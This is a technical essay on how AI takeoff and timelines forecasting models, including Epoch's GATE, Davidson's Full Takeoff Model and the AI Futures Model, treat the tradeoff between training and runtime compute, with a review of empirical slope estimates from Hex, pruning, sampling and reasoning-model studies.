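| World runtime compute at the start of 2025 | 10²⁸ FLOP a year | 10²⁷ to 10²⁹ | Estimates of the world's stock of AI chips, reduced by 1 OOM |

Epoch chose character recognition as the easiest task because it was one of the first jobs that computers took over. LeNet-4, a neural network from 1994, needed about 260,000 multiply-and-add steps to recognise a character, which Epoch rounds up to 1 million FLOP. At 20 characters per second, a year of reading takes about 6 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, which Epoch rounds up to 10¹⁵.

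For the hardest task, Epoch starts from Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 estimate that the brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, or about 3 × 10²² a year. Epoch raises this by 1 to 2 OOMs because the brain is very efficient, and uses 10²⁴ FLOP a year. That is about 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, roughly twice the default for the hardest task in Davidson's code.

Both calculations assume that work continues day and night, but a full-time employee works less than a quarter of the hours in a year. A digital worker who only matches that employee's output might therefore need about a quarter of the compute. This correction is small compared with the 2 OOMs of uncertainty that Epoch allows in each direction. The runtime needed for the hardest task matters more. The world's runtime compute at the start of 2025 would support 10,000 digital workers on that task at minimum runtime, but fewer than one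 at the cap.

Epoch chose 10% for the share of tasks already automated partly because, with the default runtime requirements, this share is consistent with the fraction of world output spent on compute, which had reached about 0.1% by the 2000s. Changing the runtime requirements therefore removes part of the justification for the 10%.

The cap is the sum of two components. The first is the 2 to 6 OOMs by which developers can raise runtime in exchange for less training, depending on the type of task. Epoch takes this range from Villalobos and Atkinson and uses the midpoint of 4. The second is 1 OOM for overtraining, which can cut runtime to about a tenth. It counts toward the cap because GATE defines minimum runtime as that of a model with the maximum amount of overtraining, so moving to an ordinary model already raises runtime about tenfold. The range for the cap, 10³ to 10⁷, matches the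 same sum at its two ends, 2 + 1 and 6 + 1.

Under this definition, switching the trade off means setting the cap to 10, which represents ordinary models that use no extra runtime. A cap of 1 instead represents a world where developers must overtrain a model to the maximum before it can do a task at all. Both values are below the recommended range, whose lowest setting still allows a hundredfold increase over ordinary runtime.

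It also affects the full-automation requirement. Equation 15 treats 10³⁶·⁵ FLOP as the training compute at which the hardest task runs with its minimum runtime compute, so the figure should include the extra compute used for overtraining. Epoch presents it as a rough central estimate from the biological anchors framework and describes no such adjustment. If that estimate is for a system that isn't overtrained, the matching figure in GATE would be 10³⁷ FLOP at a slope of 2, since 1 OOM of runtime compute is then worth half an OOM of training compute. The default would therefore understate the training compute needed for full automation by half an OOM.

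### Where the defaults and the text disagree

The main text of *GATE* gives a range of 1 to 2 for the slope. The default is 2, the value in that range at which runtime is the poorest substitute for training. The recommended range extends to 4, twice the highest value supported by the evidence in the text. Epoch describes this as roughly twofold uncertainty, "roughly consistent with the provided estimates". The lower end is consistent with them, but that doesn't explain why values above 2 deserve as much attention as values below it.

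GATE's default cap of 5 OOMs of runtime compute is more generous than Epoch's main text suggests. Epoch writes there that most individual techniques can shift at most 1 to 2 OOMs between training and runtime, and that the total span "rarely exceeds a few OOMs" even when developers combine them. One of the 5 OOMs is for overtraining, which leaves 4 to compare with "a few". The cap and the text would agree if "a few OOMs" refers to training compute, because 5 OOMs of runtime replace 2.5 OOMs of training at a slope of 2. The wording is ambiguous, but if it refers to runtime, a cap of about 3 OOMs would fit the text better.

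These disagreements partly cancel out in which tasks AI can do, but not in how much runtime compute the tasks need. A slope of 1.4, the geometric midpoint of the text's range, with a cap of 3 OOMs gives a training-equivalent gain of 2.1 OOMs, not far below the 2.5 OOMs from the defaults. But a task that requires 100 times as much training as the largest run has received needs 10,000 times its minimum runtime compute at a slope of 2, and only about 630 times at a slope of 1.4. At the lower slope, the same runtime compute would support about 16 times as many digital workers on that task, so two settings with almost the same gain can produce quite different economies.

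Using 4 OOMs as a midpoint has a further problem. The range of 2 to 6 OOMs reflects differences between types of task, and Epoch notes elsewhere in the paper that combining many outputs often helps most when software can check the answers. GATE has one cap for the whole economy, so its users can only treat the range as uncertainty about a single number. A cap of 4 OOMs therefore misses the effect of variation between tasks. If half of all tasks allowed 2 OOMs and half allowed 6, extra runtime would bring some difficult tasks within reach early and hardly help with others. The remaining tasks would hold back output, because GATE treats tasks as complements.

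Epoch's published defaults for the trade have not changed since March 2025. Its documentation lists the same four values as the paper for the slope, the cap and the two runtime requirements, with the same reasons. The documentation states the cap and the runtime of the easiest task in OOMs, as 5 and 15, so a user copying them into code must convert them to 10⁵ and 10¹⁵. Another version of the documentation, which introduces an interactive playground for changing the parameters, refers readers to the paper for the reasoning behind each estimate. The paper and the fuller documentation differ on some other parameters. For example, both set the highest possible efficiency of algorithms to 10⁴ times the 2025 level by default, but the plausible range is 50 to 10⁸ in the paper and 100 to 10¹² in the documentation.

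## What other takeoff simulators do with the trade

The Full Takeoff Model and GATE each have separate parameters for the trade. Few other models do, so readers have to work out the role of runtime compute from the other models' equations.

*GATE* uses two terms from economics. The extensive margin of automation is the share of tasks that AI can do, and the intensive margin is the number of digital workers available for those tasks. More runtime compute runs more copies, so it affects the intensive margin in almost any model. A model contains the trade only if runtime compute per task also affects the extensive margin, which means it must appear in the equation that determines which tasks AI can do.

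If a simulator has no explicit parameters for the trade, it may still include it through a definition or its data. A milestone might require AI to work at human cost, or a trend might come from tests in which runtime compute per task rose every year. Adding an explicit slope and cap to such a model risks counting the same gain twice. If neither the definitions nor the data account for runtime compute, the model omits the trade and will tend to predict new abilities too late, because the first system with an ability is often very expensive to run.

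### Increasing returns from training once

Epoch AI uses the slope to work out how much more AI could produce if the world had twice as much AI compute. It could produce more than twice as much, because the extra compute can go into both running more copies and training a better model.

The derivation needs two assumptions. With a given model, doubling runtime compute doubles output. And cutting training compute by a factor of *x* leaves output unchanged if runtime compute rises by a factor of *x*^*m*. Together they imply:

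output ∝ *I* × *T*^*m*

Here *I* is total runtime compute and *T* is training compute. Doubling *T* cuts the runtime needed for each piece of work by a factor of 2^*m*, so the same runtime compute produces 2^*m* times as much. Doubling *I* as well doubles that again. Doubling all compute therefore multiplies output by 2^(1+*m*):

| Slope | Double runtime only | Double training only | Double both |
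|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times the output | 2 times | 4 times |
| 2 | 2 times the output | 4 times | 8 times |

Epoch puts the slope at around 1 in this analysis, with substantial uncertainty, although GATE's default is 2. A high slope delays the first system that can do a task, but it increases the returns to scale, because each OOM of training compute saves more runtime compute. A modeller who picks a high slope to be cautious about dates is therefore also assuming faster growth afterwards.

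The same relation is implicit in GATE and the Full Takeoff Model. When the largest run falls short of a task's requirement, the number of digital workers on that task is proportional to *I* × *T*^*m*. With GATE's defaults, a task goes from barely feasible to its minimum runtime requirement as the largest run grows by 2.5 OOMs. If the task's runtime compute also grows by 2.5 OOMs, its digital workers increase by 7.5 OOMs, 5 of them because each worker needs less runtime compute. After that, the number of workers grows only in proportion to runtime compute.

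An obvious objection is that the trade holds only over a few OOMs. Epoch replies that it needs to hold only while the ratio of training to runtime compute stays within a fixed band. Take a slope of 1 and a band two OOMs wide, and start at the training-heavy edge. Cutting training tenfold and raising runtime tenfold leaves output unchanged and moves the ratio to the other edge. Cutting runtime a hundredfold then reduces output a hundredfold and brings the ratio back to where it started. Both kinds of compute are now a tenth of what they were and output is a hundredth, which is what the formula predicts. (Epoch's general expression for the size of this step has an exponent of 1 + *m*. It should be 1/(1 + *m*) to stay within the band, but the conclusion survives.)

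The argument assumes that the band exists at every scale. Epoch expects this assumption to fail eventually, because producing a token must take at least about one FLOP, and endless increasing returns would push the compute per token below that. Returns would increase for some number of doublings and then stop increasing.

Epoch also sketches an economy in which AI makes the chips it runs on, with fixed fractions of the chips assigned to training and production. If half go to each and both stocks start at 1, solving the equations gives an infinite number of chips after about 3.1 units of time at a slope of 1 and about 1.9 at a slope of 2. Growth starts at the same rate in both cases. The result is infinite because the model assumes unlimited trade and chips that never wear out, but the comparison shows how much the slope matters once AI output feeds back into compute.

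### The AI 2027 supplements

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), one of the research supplements published with the AI 2027 scenario in April 2025, forecasts when a "superhuman coder" will arrive. The paper defines this as an AI that can do all the coding at a leading AI company, where the company could use 5% of its compute to run 30 agents for every human engineer, each finishing tasks 30 times faster than the best engineer.

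The definition of a superhuman coder requires much more runtime than a company would need to replace its engineers. For each engineer on staff, it calls for 30 agents working at 30 times the speed, which do the work of 900 top engineers. An AI that needed 900 times as much runtime per task could therefore still replace the staff one for one. If the cap allowed it, that factor of almost 3 OOMs would make up for nearly 3 OOMs of missing training at a slope of 1, or nearly 1.5 at a slope of 2. The company could automate its coding that much earlier, but the system wouldn't qualify as a superhuman coder in the model.

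Lifland and Jurkovic's simpler method extrapolates the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that AI can complete with a given reliability. They require the AI to be at least as fast and cheap as a person. Runtime enters the forecast as a delay while AI that works at human cost becomes 30 times faster and cheaper. Lifland's median for this delay is 6.9 months, with an 80% interval of 1 to 48. For the time-horizon method they shorten it to 4 months, because AIs in the tests behind the trend were already perhaps 5 to 10 times cheaper than people on average. A developer could instead spend that margin on more runtime per task. At slopes of 1 to 2 OOMs of runtime per OOM of training, it would be worth between 0.35 and 1 OOM of training.

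The delay is too uncertain, and has too many causes, to serve as evidence about the slope. If effective training compute grew by one OOM a year, 6.9 months would be about 0.6 OOMs. A thirtyfold fall in cost is about 1.5 OOMs, which gives a slope of roughly 2.6. But the ends of the delay's interval give slopes of 18 and 0.4, and cheaper chips and better algorithms account for some of the fall in cost.

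Their second method starts from RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and scores the AI on the best of several attempts, so the starting point already includes some extra runtime. Lifland later adds about 6 months for AI to learn to work without outside feedback, an estimate based on how much scores fall without repeated attempts.

*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) covers what happens after the superhuman coder, with no further increase in training compute. It gives a 30% chance that, without better algorithms, an AI as good as the best human researcher would need more training compute than the coder did. In that case, Kokotajlo and Lifland expect human researchers to take about 5 years to close the gap without AI help. Extra runtime compute might close part of the gap, but the same requirement for 30 times the agents at 30 times the speed rules out a slower or more expensive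 system.

A shortage of runtime compute isn't the reason. In AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, a leading company runs about a million AI copies at 50 times human speed by the end of 2027, using 6% of its compute. Even if each copy needed a hundred times the runtime compute, together they would do as much thinking as 500,000 people.

### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project, which includes Kokotajlo and Lifland, replaced both supplements in December 2025. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) starts with the arrival of an Automated Coder, an AI that can replace a company's whole coding staff. The share of coding tasks that AI can automate rises along an S-shaped curve with the logarithm of effective training compute, and the curve doesn't include runtime per task.

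Runtime enters in the next step. Each coding task has a threshold, *Eᵢ*, in effective training compute, *E*. Below the threshold, AI contributes nothing to the task, however much runtime compute it has. Above it:

coding work per unit of runtime compute = η_init × (*E* / *Eᵢ*)^η_slope

This is half of the trade, because training beyond the threshold reduces the compute needed to run the AI, as overtraining does, but extra runtime compute can't make up for training that falls short of the threshold. In the terms used for GATE, the runtime cap is 1 and the training-equivalent gain is zero.

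The equation would still describe the whole trade if *Eᵢ* were the point at which AI can only just do the task, at enormous expense. It would then give the same curve as GATE's rule, with η_slope as the tradeoff slope and a very low η_init. Whether it covers the whole trade therefore depends on how expensive AI is allowed to be at the threshold. The definition of an Automated Coder includes an efficiency standard, so a company could have a very expensive equivalent years before one appears in the model.

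The AI Futures Project's August 2026 update gives some idea of how much this omission matters. It includes a simple forecast based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. In the full model, the median uplift when the Automated Coder arrives is 32x. Kokotajlo uses 20x in the simple forecast because the full model ignores the possibility of using AI on coding tasks that it does less efficiently than people. He puts current uplift at 2x and expects the excess over 1 to double every 5 months. At that rate, uplift reaches 20x after about 21 months and 32x after about 25, so the correction moves the Automated Coder's forecast arrival 3 to 4 months earlier.

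That is far less than the five years by which the trade moved Davidson's best guess. But the two corrections aren't equivalent, because Kokotajlo's is a guess about one milestone in one occupation, in a model where AI progresses much faster. Another argument is that runtime compute can't do much for difficult work. On METR's coding tasks, GPT-4o levels off at tasks that take people about ten minutes, however many tokens it uses, while GPT-5 reaches tasks that take them more than two hours.

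The model's data can also include effects of the trade. One of the model's three methods for estimating the Automated Coder's training requirement extrapolates the time horizon against effective training compute. If part of the past rise in time horizons came from using more runtime compute per task, this method counts that part as a result of training and better algorithms. Another method extrapolates revenue and, according to the August update, ignores changes in the fraction of compute that companies use for runtime.

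The same update simulates the leading company's training run explicitly, so software improvements take effect only through training. This slows takeoff somewhat. It also makes it more important that the simulator leaves out the option of using more runtime compute in place of training compute, since a company can give an existing model more runtime without waiting for another run.

### Software feedback and simpler models

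Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (2025) addresses a narrower question than Davidson's earlier Full Takeoff Model. It starts when AI can replace each researcher at an AI company with 30 equally capable systems that think 30 times as fast. Compute then stays constant, and all further progress comes from software.

Davidson and Houlden count runtime techniques, including those behind OpenAI's reasoning model o1, as software, which hides the trade. If a technique improves answers by using a hundred times the runtime compute, the same chips can run only a hundredth as many AI researchers. But their model makes research labour proportional to the level of software, so such a technique would increase the labour supply in the model.

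Strict proportionality also leads to an error in the other direction. When an algorithm doubles the efficiency of both training and running AI, Epoch's relation implies that labour rises by a factor of 2^(1+*m*), rather than just doubling, because the company gets better researchers as well as more of them. This affects whether progress can accelerate without more compute. In the standard argument, progress accelerates if software doubles more than once for each doubling of cumulative research effort. Under Epoch's relation, that threshold falls to half a doubling at a slope of 1 and a third at a slope of 2, for as long as the trade lasts. Davidson and Houlden do raise their estimates to allow for smarter AI, as the AI Futures Project notes, so that adjustment includes the slope's effect.

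Simpler models tend to omit the trade. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) makes the time horizon a function of effective training compute alone. This could overstate the delay from a shortage or policy that limits training compute but not runtime compute, because developers could respond by running their existing AI models for longer.

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) has 8 parameters, against 33 in the AI Futures Model. The automated share of AI research again follows an S-shaped curve in the logarithm of effective compute, and training and runtime efficiency improve at the same rate. A modeller could add the trade by shifting the curve left by the training-equivalent gain, but would also have to raise the runtime requirement of the newly automatable tasks. Otherwise the model would underestimate the compute needed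 to run that labour.

The table puts all of these models in the common convention.

| Model | Where runtime enters | Slope | Runtime cap | Training-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full Takeoff Model | Runtime per digital worker | 1 and 2 in Davidson's examples | 10 to 1,000 at slope 1; 100 to 1 million at slope 2 | 1 to 3 OOMs |
| *GATE* | Capability and runtime per digital worker | 2 | 100,000 | 2.5 OOMs |
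| Epoch AI, increasing returns | Output, as *I* × *T*^*m* | About 1 | A band for the ratio of training to runtime | Depends on the band |
| Lifland and Jurkovic | Delay of 4 or 6.9 months | Hidden in the delay | Human cost per task | Hidden in the delay |
| Kokotajlo and Lifland | Definitions of the milestones | None | Fixed by the definitions | None |
| AI Futures Project | Efficiency on tasks past their threshold | η_slope, above the threshold only | 1 | 0 |
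| Davidson and Houlden | Level of software | Hidden in the software estimates | None | Hidden in the software estimates |
| *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* | Nowhere | None | 1 | 0 |
| METR | Efficiency of running AI | None | 1 | 0 |

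## Estimating how much runtime replaces a given amount of training

Most modellers who estimate the tradeoff slope put it between 1 and 2. These estimates come from a handful of experiments, the first of which was on a board game. Nearly all of the experiments predate reasoning models, which developers train to think at length before answering.

### How to measure a slope

An experimenter trains several models with different amounts of compute, runs each on the same tasks at several runtime budgets, and scores every combination. Any two combinations with the same score form an equal-performance pair. If one model has a tenth of the training compute and needs 30 times the runtime compute to match the other, the slope between them is log₁₀(30), or about 1.5. Many such pairs trace out the curve.

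Often nobody has published the full grid, only one curve of score against training compute and another of score against runtime compute. Where both curves are straight on a logarithmic axis, their steepness is enough:

*m* = (score gained per OOM of training) / (score gained per OOM of runtime)

If a score rises by 45 points for each OOM of training and 30 points for each OOM of runtime, then *m* is 1.5.

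Counting runtime in tokens instead of FLOP can overstate how much runtime compute is needed to replace training, because a model with more training is usually larger and uses more compute per token. As a rule of thumb, Villalobos and Atkinson put the compute for a single inference near the square root of the training compute. GPT-3, for example, took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train and about 3 × 10¹¹ for one inference. By that rule, a model with one OOM less training uses half an OOM less compute per token, so a slope counted in tokens is about 0.5 too high. If both models in MIRI's GPQA-diamond comparison follow the rule, the slope of 1.2 OOMs of tokens per OOM of training is only about 0.7 in FLOP.

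The other mistake is to compare models on different tasks. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* points out that runtime per task has grown partly because AI now completes larger tasks, which take more tokens whoever does them. Comparing the average runtime of two generations of models, each on the hardest work it can do, would therefore count part of that growth as a substitute for training.

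### Hex

The first clean measurement comes from Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing tokens on a diamond-shaped board, each trying to connect their own two sides. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, chose Hex because its rules are simple and larger boards make it harder. He trained about 200 models with AlphaZero, an algorithm that learns a game by playing against itself and uses a tree search to look ahead. The networks ranged from one layer of one neuron to eight layers of 1,024, and the boards from 3×3 to 9×9. He saved 2,800 snapshots during training and had them play each other about 700 million times to calculate their Elo ratings, the skill ratings used in chess. He gave MoHex, a program that plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9, a rating of zero, which is the top of the scale.

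Jones mainly wanted to know whether experiments on small boards, which take little compute, predict the results of experiments on large boards, which take much more. He found that they do. In the middle of the range, each tenfold increase in training compute adds about 500 Elo on every board size. A player with twice its opponent's compute wins about two games in three.

Jones measured the trade between training and runtime compute as a side result. During training, every model searched 64 positions ("nodes") per move. On the 9×9 board, Jones then let snapshots of the models search 1 to 512 nodes and drew lines through the combinations of training and test compute that reached the same Elo. The lines were straight on logarithmic axes. Each tenfold increase in training compute replaced about a fifteenfold increase in test compute (a slope of about 1.2 OOMs per OOM), down to the minimum of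 one node.

Jones had expected that it would take much more runtime compute to replace a given amount of training compute, and was surprised that the rate was so close to even. His explanation is that search at test time only has to find a good move in one position, whereas training has to improve play across all positions.

The experiment is a better measurement than most later ones because one person controlled every variable and perfect play gave an absolute standard. But its largest training runs used only about 10¹⁷ FLOP, 19 orders of magnitude below Davidson's best guess for full automation.

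### The 2023 review, technique by technique

Villalobos and Atkinson collected data on several ways of trading runtime for training and fitted curves to four of them. They defined a technique's span as the part of its equal-performance curve where the marginal exchange rate is better than 6 to 1 in either direction. At one end of the span, replacing a little more training takes six times as much runtime, measured in OOMs, and at the other end it takes a sixth as much. The slopes below are averages over the span.

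| Technique | Data | Training (OOMs) | Runtime (OOMs) | Slope, *m* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overtraining | Language models | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Tree search, weak play | Hex | 1 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Tree search, strong play | Hex | 1.6 | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| Pruning | Image models | 0.7 | 1 | 1.4 |
| Repeated sampling, every answer checked | Code | 2 to 4 | 3 to 6 | 1.5 to 2 |
| Repeated sampling, ten answers checked | Code | 1 | 1.45 | 1.45 |
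| Chain of thought | None suitable | Not measured | Not measured | Unknown |

**Overtraining.** A language model with *N* parameters trained on *D* tokens takes about 6*ND* FLOP to train and 2*N* FLOP to produce a token. A developer can therefore reduce runtime compute by shrinking the model, and make up for the smaller size by training on more data. Villalobos and Atkinson used the Chinchilla scaling law, which predicts a model's error from *N* and *D*, and found that 1.2 OOMs of extra training cut runtime by 0.7 OOMs. Their review also gives a rounder example of 2 OOMs of training for 1 OOM of runtime, a slope of 0.5.

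The slope varies widely around its average. If *x* is the improvement from 1% more parameters and *y* the improvement from 1% more data, their equations imply that the slope at any point is *y* / (*x* − *y*). When a model of given quality is trained with the least compute, *x* equals *y* and the slope is infinite, so a developer can make the model slightly smaller with almost no extra training compute. The slope falls to 1 when *x* is twice *y*, and to a sixth, the edge of the span, when *x* is seven times *y*. The tradeoff therefore depends heavily on where a developer starts on this curve. In 2023, Villalobos and Atkinson placed most models at the end that minimizes training compute. Meta has since moved away from it, training Llama 2 on 2 trillion tokens and Llama 3 on 15 trillion, far more than the amount that would minimize training compute under the Chinchilla law.

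Villalobos and Atkinson repeated and extended Jones's tree search experiments on the game Hex, but fitted only models that shared one rule for scaling up, so that only the search varied. Playing strength followed an S-curve in training compute and another in the number of search nodes. For weak players, about 1.6 OOMs of runtime compute replaced 1 OOM of training compute. Close to perfect play the rate nearly reversed, and at perfect play the trade was no longer possible, because the strongest models needed some search however much training they had. The maximum span was 1.6 OOMs for both kinds of compute, but this doesn't imply a slope of 1, because the two maxima come from opposite ends of the skill range. Jones's slope of 1.2 lies between the slopes for weak and near-perfect players, as expected if his straight lines average over players of different strength.

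To prune a model, the developer deletes the smallest weights, resets the rest to their starting values, trains again, and repeats. Deleting 20% of the remaining weights per round until a tenth are left multiplies training compute by about 4.5, or 0.65 OOMs, and cuts runtime tenfold. The slope is then about 1.5 OOMs of runtime saved per OOM of training added, close to the paper's result for the largest models in its data. The paper also reports that larger models could shed more weights for less extra training, but it attributes this to overfitting and does not predict it for language models.

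**Repeated sampling.** The review's main data on picking the best of many answers come from AlphaCode, DeepMind's system for programming contests. If a computer can check every answer, extra samples keep helping, and Villalobos and Atkinson estimate that up to 6 OOMs of runtime could replace 3 or 4 OOMs of training. Most of that is extrapolation, over about twice the range of the data. If only ten answers can be submitted, the benefit levels off sooner, and 1.45 OOMs of runtime replace 1 OOM of training. On easier mathematics problems, extra samples from Google's Minerva eventually stopped helping even when every answer was checked.

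The caption to one of their illustrations gives a different figure for what looks like the same trade. In the caption, a small model matches one with ten times the training after "3 OOM of additional inference compute", while the main text gives 1.5 OOM. The larger figure seems to be measured from the small model's unaided runtime, and the smaller one from the runtime of the model it is imitating. Takeoff models need the smaller kind of figure, because they multiply the runtime of a system that has enough training for the task. A modeller who used the caption's figure would get a slope of 3, which is within GATE's recommended range but measures a different quantity.

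Villalobos and Atkinson found too little data to fit a curve for chain of thought, the technique that later mattered most. In 2023, users could ask a model to reason step by step or not, but they couldn't vary how much it reasoned. The closest thing to an adjustable version that Villalobos and Atkinson found was Tree of Thoughts, which searches over lines of reasoning. Its accuracy rose steadily with the logarithm of the number of nodes.

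The paper draws rough rules from this evidence. For most language tasks, it gives a slope of 1 to 2, which is the range GATE cites. In tasks that involve sequential reasoning or break into easier parts, 2 to 3 OOMs of extra runtime compute save about 2 OOMs of training compute, a slope of 1 to 1.5. Where answers are easy to check, 5 to 6 OOMs of runtime save 3 to 4 of training, a slope of roughly 1.5. In the other direction, 1 to 2 OOMs of extra training save at least 1 OOM of runtime, which puts the slope between 0.5 and 1.

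### Which figures reached the takeoff models

*GATE* is mostly about harder work, which the rule for sequential reasoning arguably fits better than the rule for ordinary language tasks. The sequential reasoning rule has a slope of at most 1.5. Epoch AI's *Train once deploy many AI and increasing returns* takes its slope of around 1 from the same body of research.

GATE also applies its single slope, *m*, to the OOM of runtime compute in its cap that represents undoing overtraining, so that OOM replaces half an OOM of training compute. Under Villalobos and Atkinson's rule for overtraining, it would replace 1 to 2 OOMs.

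Davidson can't have taken his slope from the published review, because it came out a month after his summary. He may still have known its figures, since Epoch published a first article on the tradeoff in 2022 and Villalobos and Atkinson thank him for comments on drafts. The only evidence in his summary is OpenAI's result comparing 100 solutions with a thirtyfold larger model.

The slope implied by that result depends heavily on how compute is counted. Dividing 2 OOMs of samples by 1.5 OOMs of model size gives a slope of about 1.35. But a model 30 times larger uses about 30 times as much compute per token, so 100 answers from the small model use only about 3.3 times the compute of one answer from the large one, or half an OOM. If both models trained on the same amount of data, the large one used 30 times the training compute, and the slope is about 0.35. Checking the solutions also takes compute,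 and if it took as much as writing them, the slope would be nearer 0.55. With or without checking, the evidence supports a lower slope than the 1 and 2 in Davidson's illustrations, meaning that it takes less runtime compute to replace a given amount of training compute.

### Reasoning models

Developers can set how long a reasoning model thinks, a control that was missing in 2023. Toby Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (November 2025) used this to compare runtime with reinforcement learning (RL), the stage of training in which a model attempts problems and is rewarded for correct answers. Pretraining, the much older stage, teaches a model to predict the next token of text.

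Ord started from two charts that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. Both plot scores on AIME, an American mathematics competition, over a hundredfold range of compute. Extra runtime raised the score from about 20% to 80%, and extra RL raised it from about 33% to 66%. RL therefore added about 17 points per OOM and runtime added 30, a ratio of 0.55. A later chart covering o1 and its successor o3 shows the score rising from about 26% to 88% over four OOMs of RL, which gives a ratio of 0.52.

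Ord then checked the ratio another way. OpenAI gave o3 about ten times as much RL as o1, and o3 reached the same scores with about a third of the tokens. GPT-5 likewise needed about a third of o3's tokens on a programming benchmark and on GPQA Diamond. The GPT-5 comparison is weaker evidence, because Ord doesn't know how much RL GPT-5 had and infers from the pattern that it was ten times more. By his rule, 10 times the RL is worth 3 times the runtime and 10,000 times the RL is worth 100 times the runtime, which is a slope of 0.5 in the common convention.

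For pretraining, Ord cites Jones and the 2023 review by Villalobos and Atkinson for a rule that 1,000 times the runtime matches 100 times the training, a log-log slope of 1.5. Jones's rate gives about 225 times the runtime to match 100 times the training, so the 1,000 figure comes more from the review. The slope of 1.5 is also the midpoint of the range of 1 to 2 implied by Ord's earlier essay for Forethought.

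The slope of 0.5 is for RL compute alone, which is not a variable in any takeoff model. Training compute in GATE or the Full Takeoff Model covers the whole run. If RL is a share *s* of the run and a developer slightly increases only the RL, the slope for total training compute is 0.5 / *s*. In Ord's example, the step from o1 to o3 raised total training compute from 1.01 to 1.1 times the pretraining compute, less than 0.04 OOMs, and cut runtime by a factor of 3. That is a slope of about 13, which explains why RL was so worthwhile for companies with heavy use. Once RL matches pretraining, as xAI's launch chart for Grok 4 suggested it had there by July 2025, a tenfold increase in RL multiplies the whole run by 5.5, and the slope is about 0.65.

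Developers can also scale pretraining and RL together. If the two gains add, ten times the pretraining is equivalent to 1.5 OOMs of runtime and ten times the RL to another 0.5, so ten times the whole run is equivalent to 2 OOMs. On these numbers, a developer maximizing capability would put a quarter of the training compute into RL. At that split, the slope for total training compute is 2 regardless of which stage gets the next bit of compute. Ord's figures therefore imply GATE's default of 2, which Epoch chose by an unrelated method. However, this assumes that the gains add, and the 1.5 comes from models that did no long reasoning.

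Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts much of this, including that adding runtime often seems more efficient than adding RL on tasks a model can solve with more runtime. But it treats the figure of 10,000 with caution, because OpenAI removed the numbers from the axes of the original charts and Ord read the slopes off a small number of points. The RL slope also depends on the algorithm. In one study of RL scaling, at much smaller scale than o1, a method called Scaled RL improved with compute more than twice as fast as GRPO, a common alternative. If RL has become twice as productive since o3, the RL slope is 1 instead of 0.5, and the sum for the whole run is 2.5 instead of 2.

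However, Ord measured runtime mostly as longer reasoning, and Epoch AI notes in a footnote to the same piece that he mostly left out other uses, such as picking the best of many answers. If including those uses improved the returns to runtime, every slope would be lower.

Epoch also estimates that the cost of reaching a fixed level of capability falls by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 each year. One of its examples shows again why token counts are misleading. To score about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, o4-mini needed 43 million output tokens in April 2025, and GPT-5.2 needed 5 million in December. The number of tokens fell almost ninefold, but the cost fell only about threefold because each token cost more.

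The yearly figure allows a rough check on the slope, *m*. GATE and the Full Takeoff Model both assume that each OOM of growth in the largest training run cuts the cost of a task beyond a system's ordinary reach by *m* OOMs. If runs grow by 0.7 OOMs a year, the starting rate in Davidson's toy model, a slope of 2 would cut costs 25-fold a year even without better chips. Epoch's figure of 5 to 10 times a year is 0.7 to 1 OOM, which fits a slope of no more than 1 to 1.4. This check is weak because the cheapest model that reaches last year's score is seldom the one with the largest training run, and Epoch warns that small models trained to imitate large ones do disproportionately well on benchmarks. Still, it doesn't support the upper half of GATE's range.

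### Does the slope stay constant?

Many curves have a roughly constant slope in the middle. Jones's lines for Hex were straight at several levels of strength. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) recounts that Elo rises with the logarithm of training compute at the same rate on every Hex board, and that agents for Connect Four and Pentago scale similarly. Ord finds that a hundredfold increase in runtime compute commonly takes a reasoning model from 20% to 80% on AIME and on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles. When the gains from training and runtime are both steady, their ratio is steady too. Villalobos and Atkinson expect constant spans wherever models are far from perfect performance, and AI starts out doing badly at much of the work that takeoff models forecast.

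The slope *m* changes near the ends of these curves, because each curve is part of an S and flattens there. Jones found that a single snapshot's strength is a sigmoid function of its search budget, and *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) extrapolates his data accurately with a formula designed to allow bends. As the runtime curve flattens, the denominator of *m* goes to zero and *m* rises without limit, whereas *m* falls as the training curve flattens.

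The clearest recent case is *Parcae* (2026), which studies language models that pass their input through the same layers repeatedly and so can use more compute per token without more parameters. It fits training and runtime with one equation:

error = error floor set by training + *Z* × exp(−*z* × *n* / *μ*)

Here *n* is the number of passes at runtime, *μ* is the average number during training, and *Z* and *z* are constants fitted to the data. Each extra pass removes a fixed fraction of the remaining gap to the floor, so the equal-error curves can't be straight lines. At four model scales, the gains levelled off near *n* = *μ*, so in this design a developer who wants useful extra runtime has to use more compute in training too. Looping works differently from longer reasoning or more samples, so the result doesn't carry over directly to them, but it is one of the few joint laws for training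 and runtime compute that anyone has fitted to language models.

A single slope also conflicts with the review GATE took it from. Villalobos and Atkinson conclude that saving 1 OOM of either kind of compute usually takes somewhat more than 1 OOM of the other. A constant slope above 1 allows this in only one direction. If 2 OOMs of runtime replace 1 OOM of training everywhere, then saving 1 OOM of runtime takes only half an OOM of training, which contradicts their conclusion. Their observation needs a curve with a slope above 1 where developers are saving training and below 1 where they are saving runtime. They describe three such curve shapes, none of them a straight line, which differ in whether returns saturate and whether the span shrinks or grows with scale.

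Because of the bend, a constant slope fitted to the whole span overstates the runtime needed for tasks just beyond the frontier, which are the tasks AI would take over first. Suppose the first OOM of extra runtime replaces a whole OOM of training and the second replaces half. Together, 2 OOMs of runtime replace 1.5 of training, an average of 1.33 OOMs of runtime per OOM of training. That average is correct for a task 1.5 OOMs of training out of reach, which needs 100 times the ordinary runtime. But for a task 1 OOM out of reach, it gives about 21 times the ordinary runtime instead of 10.

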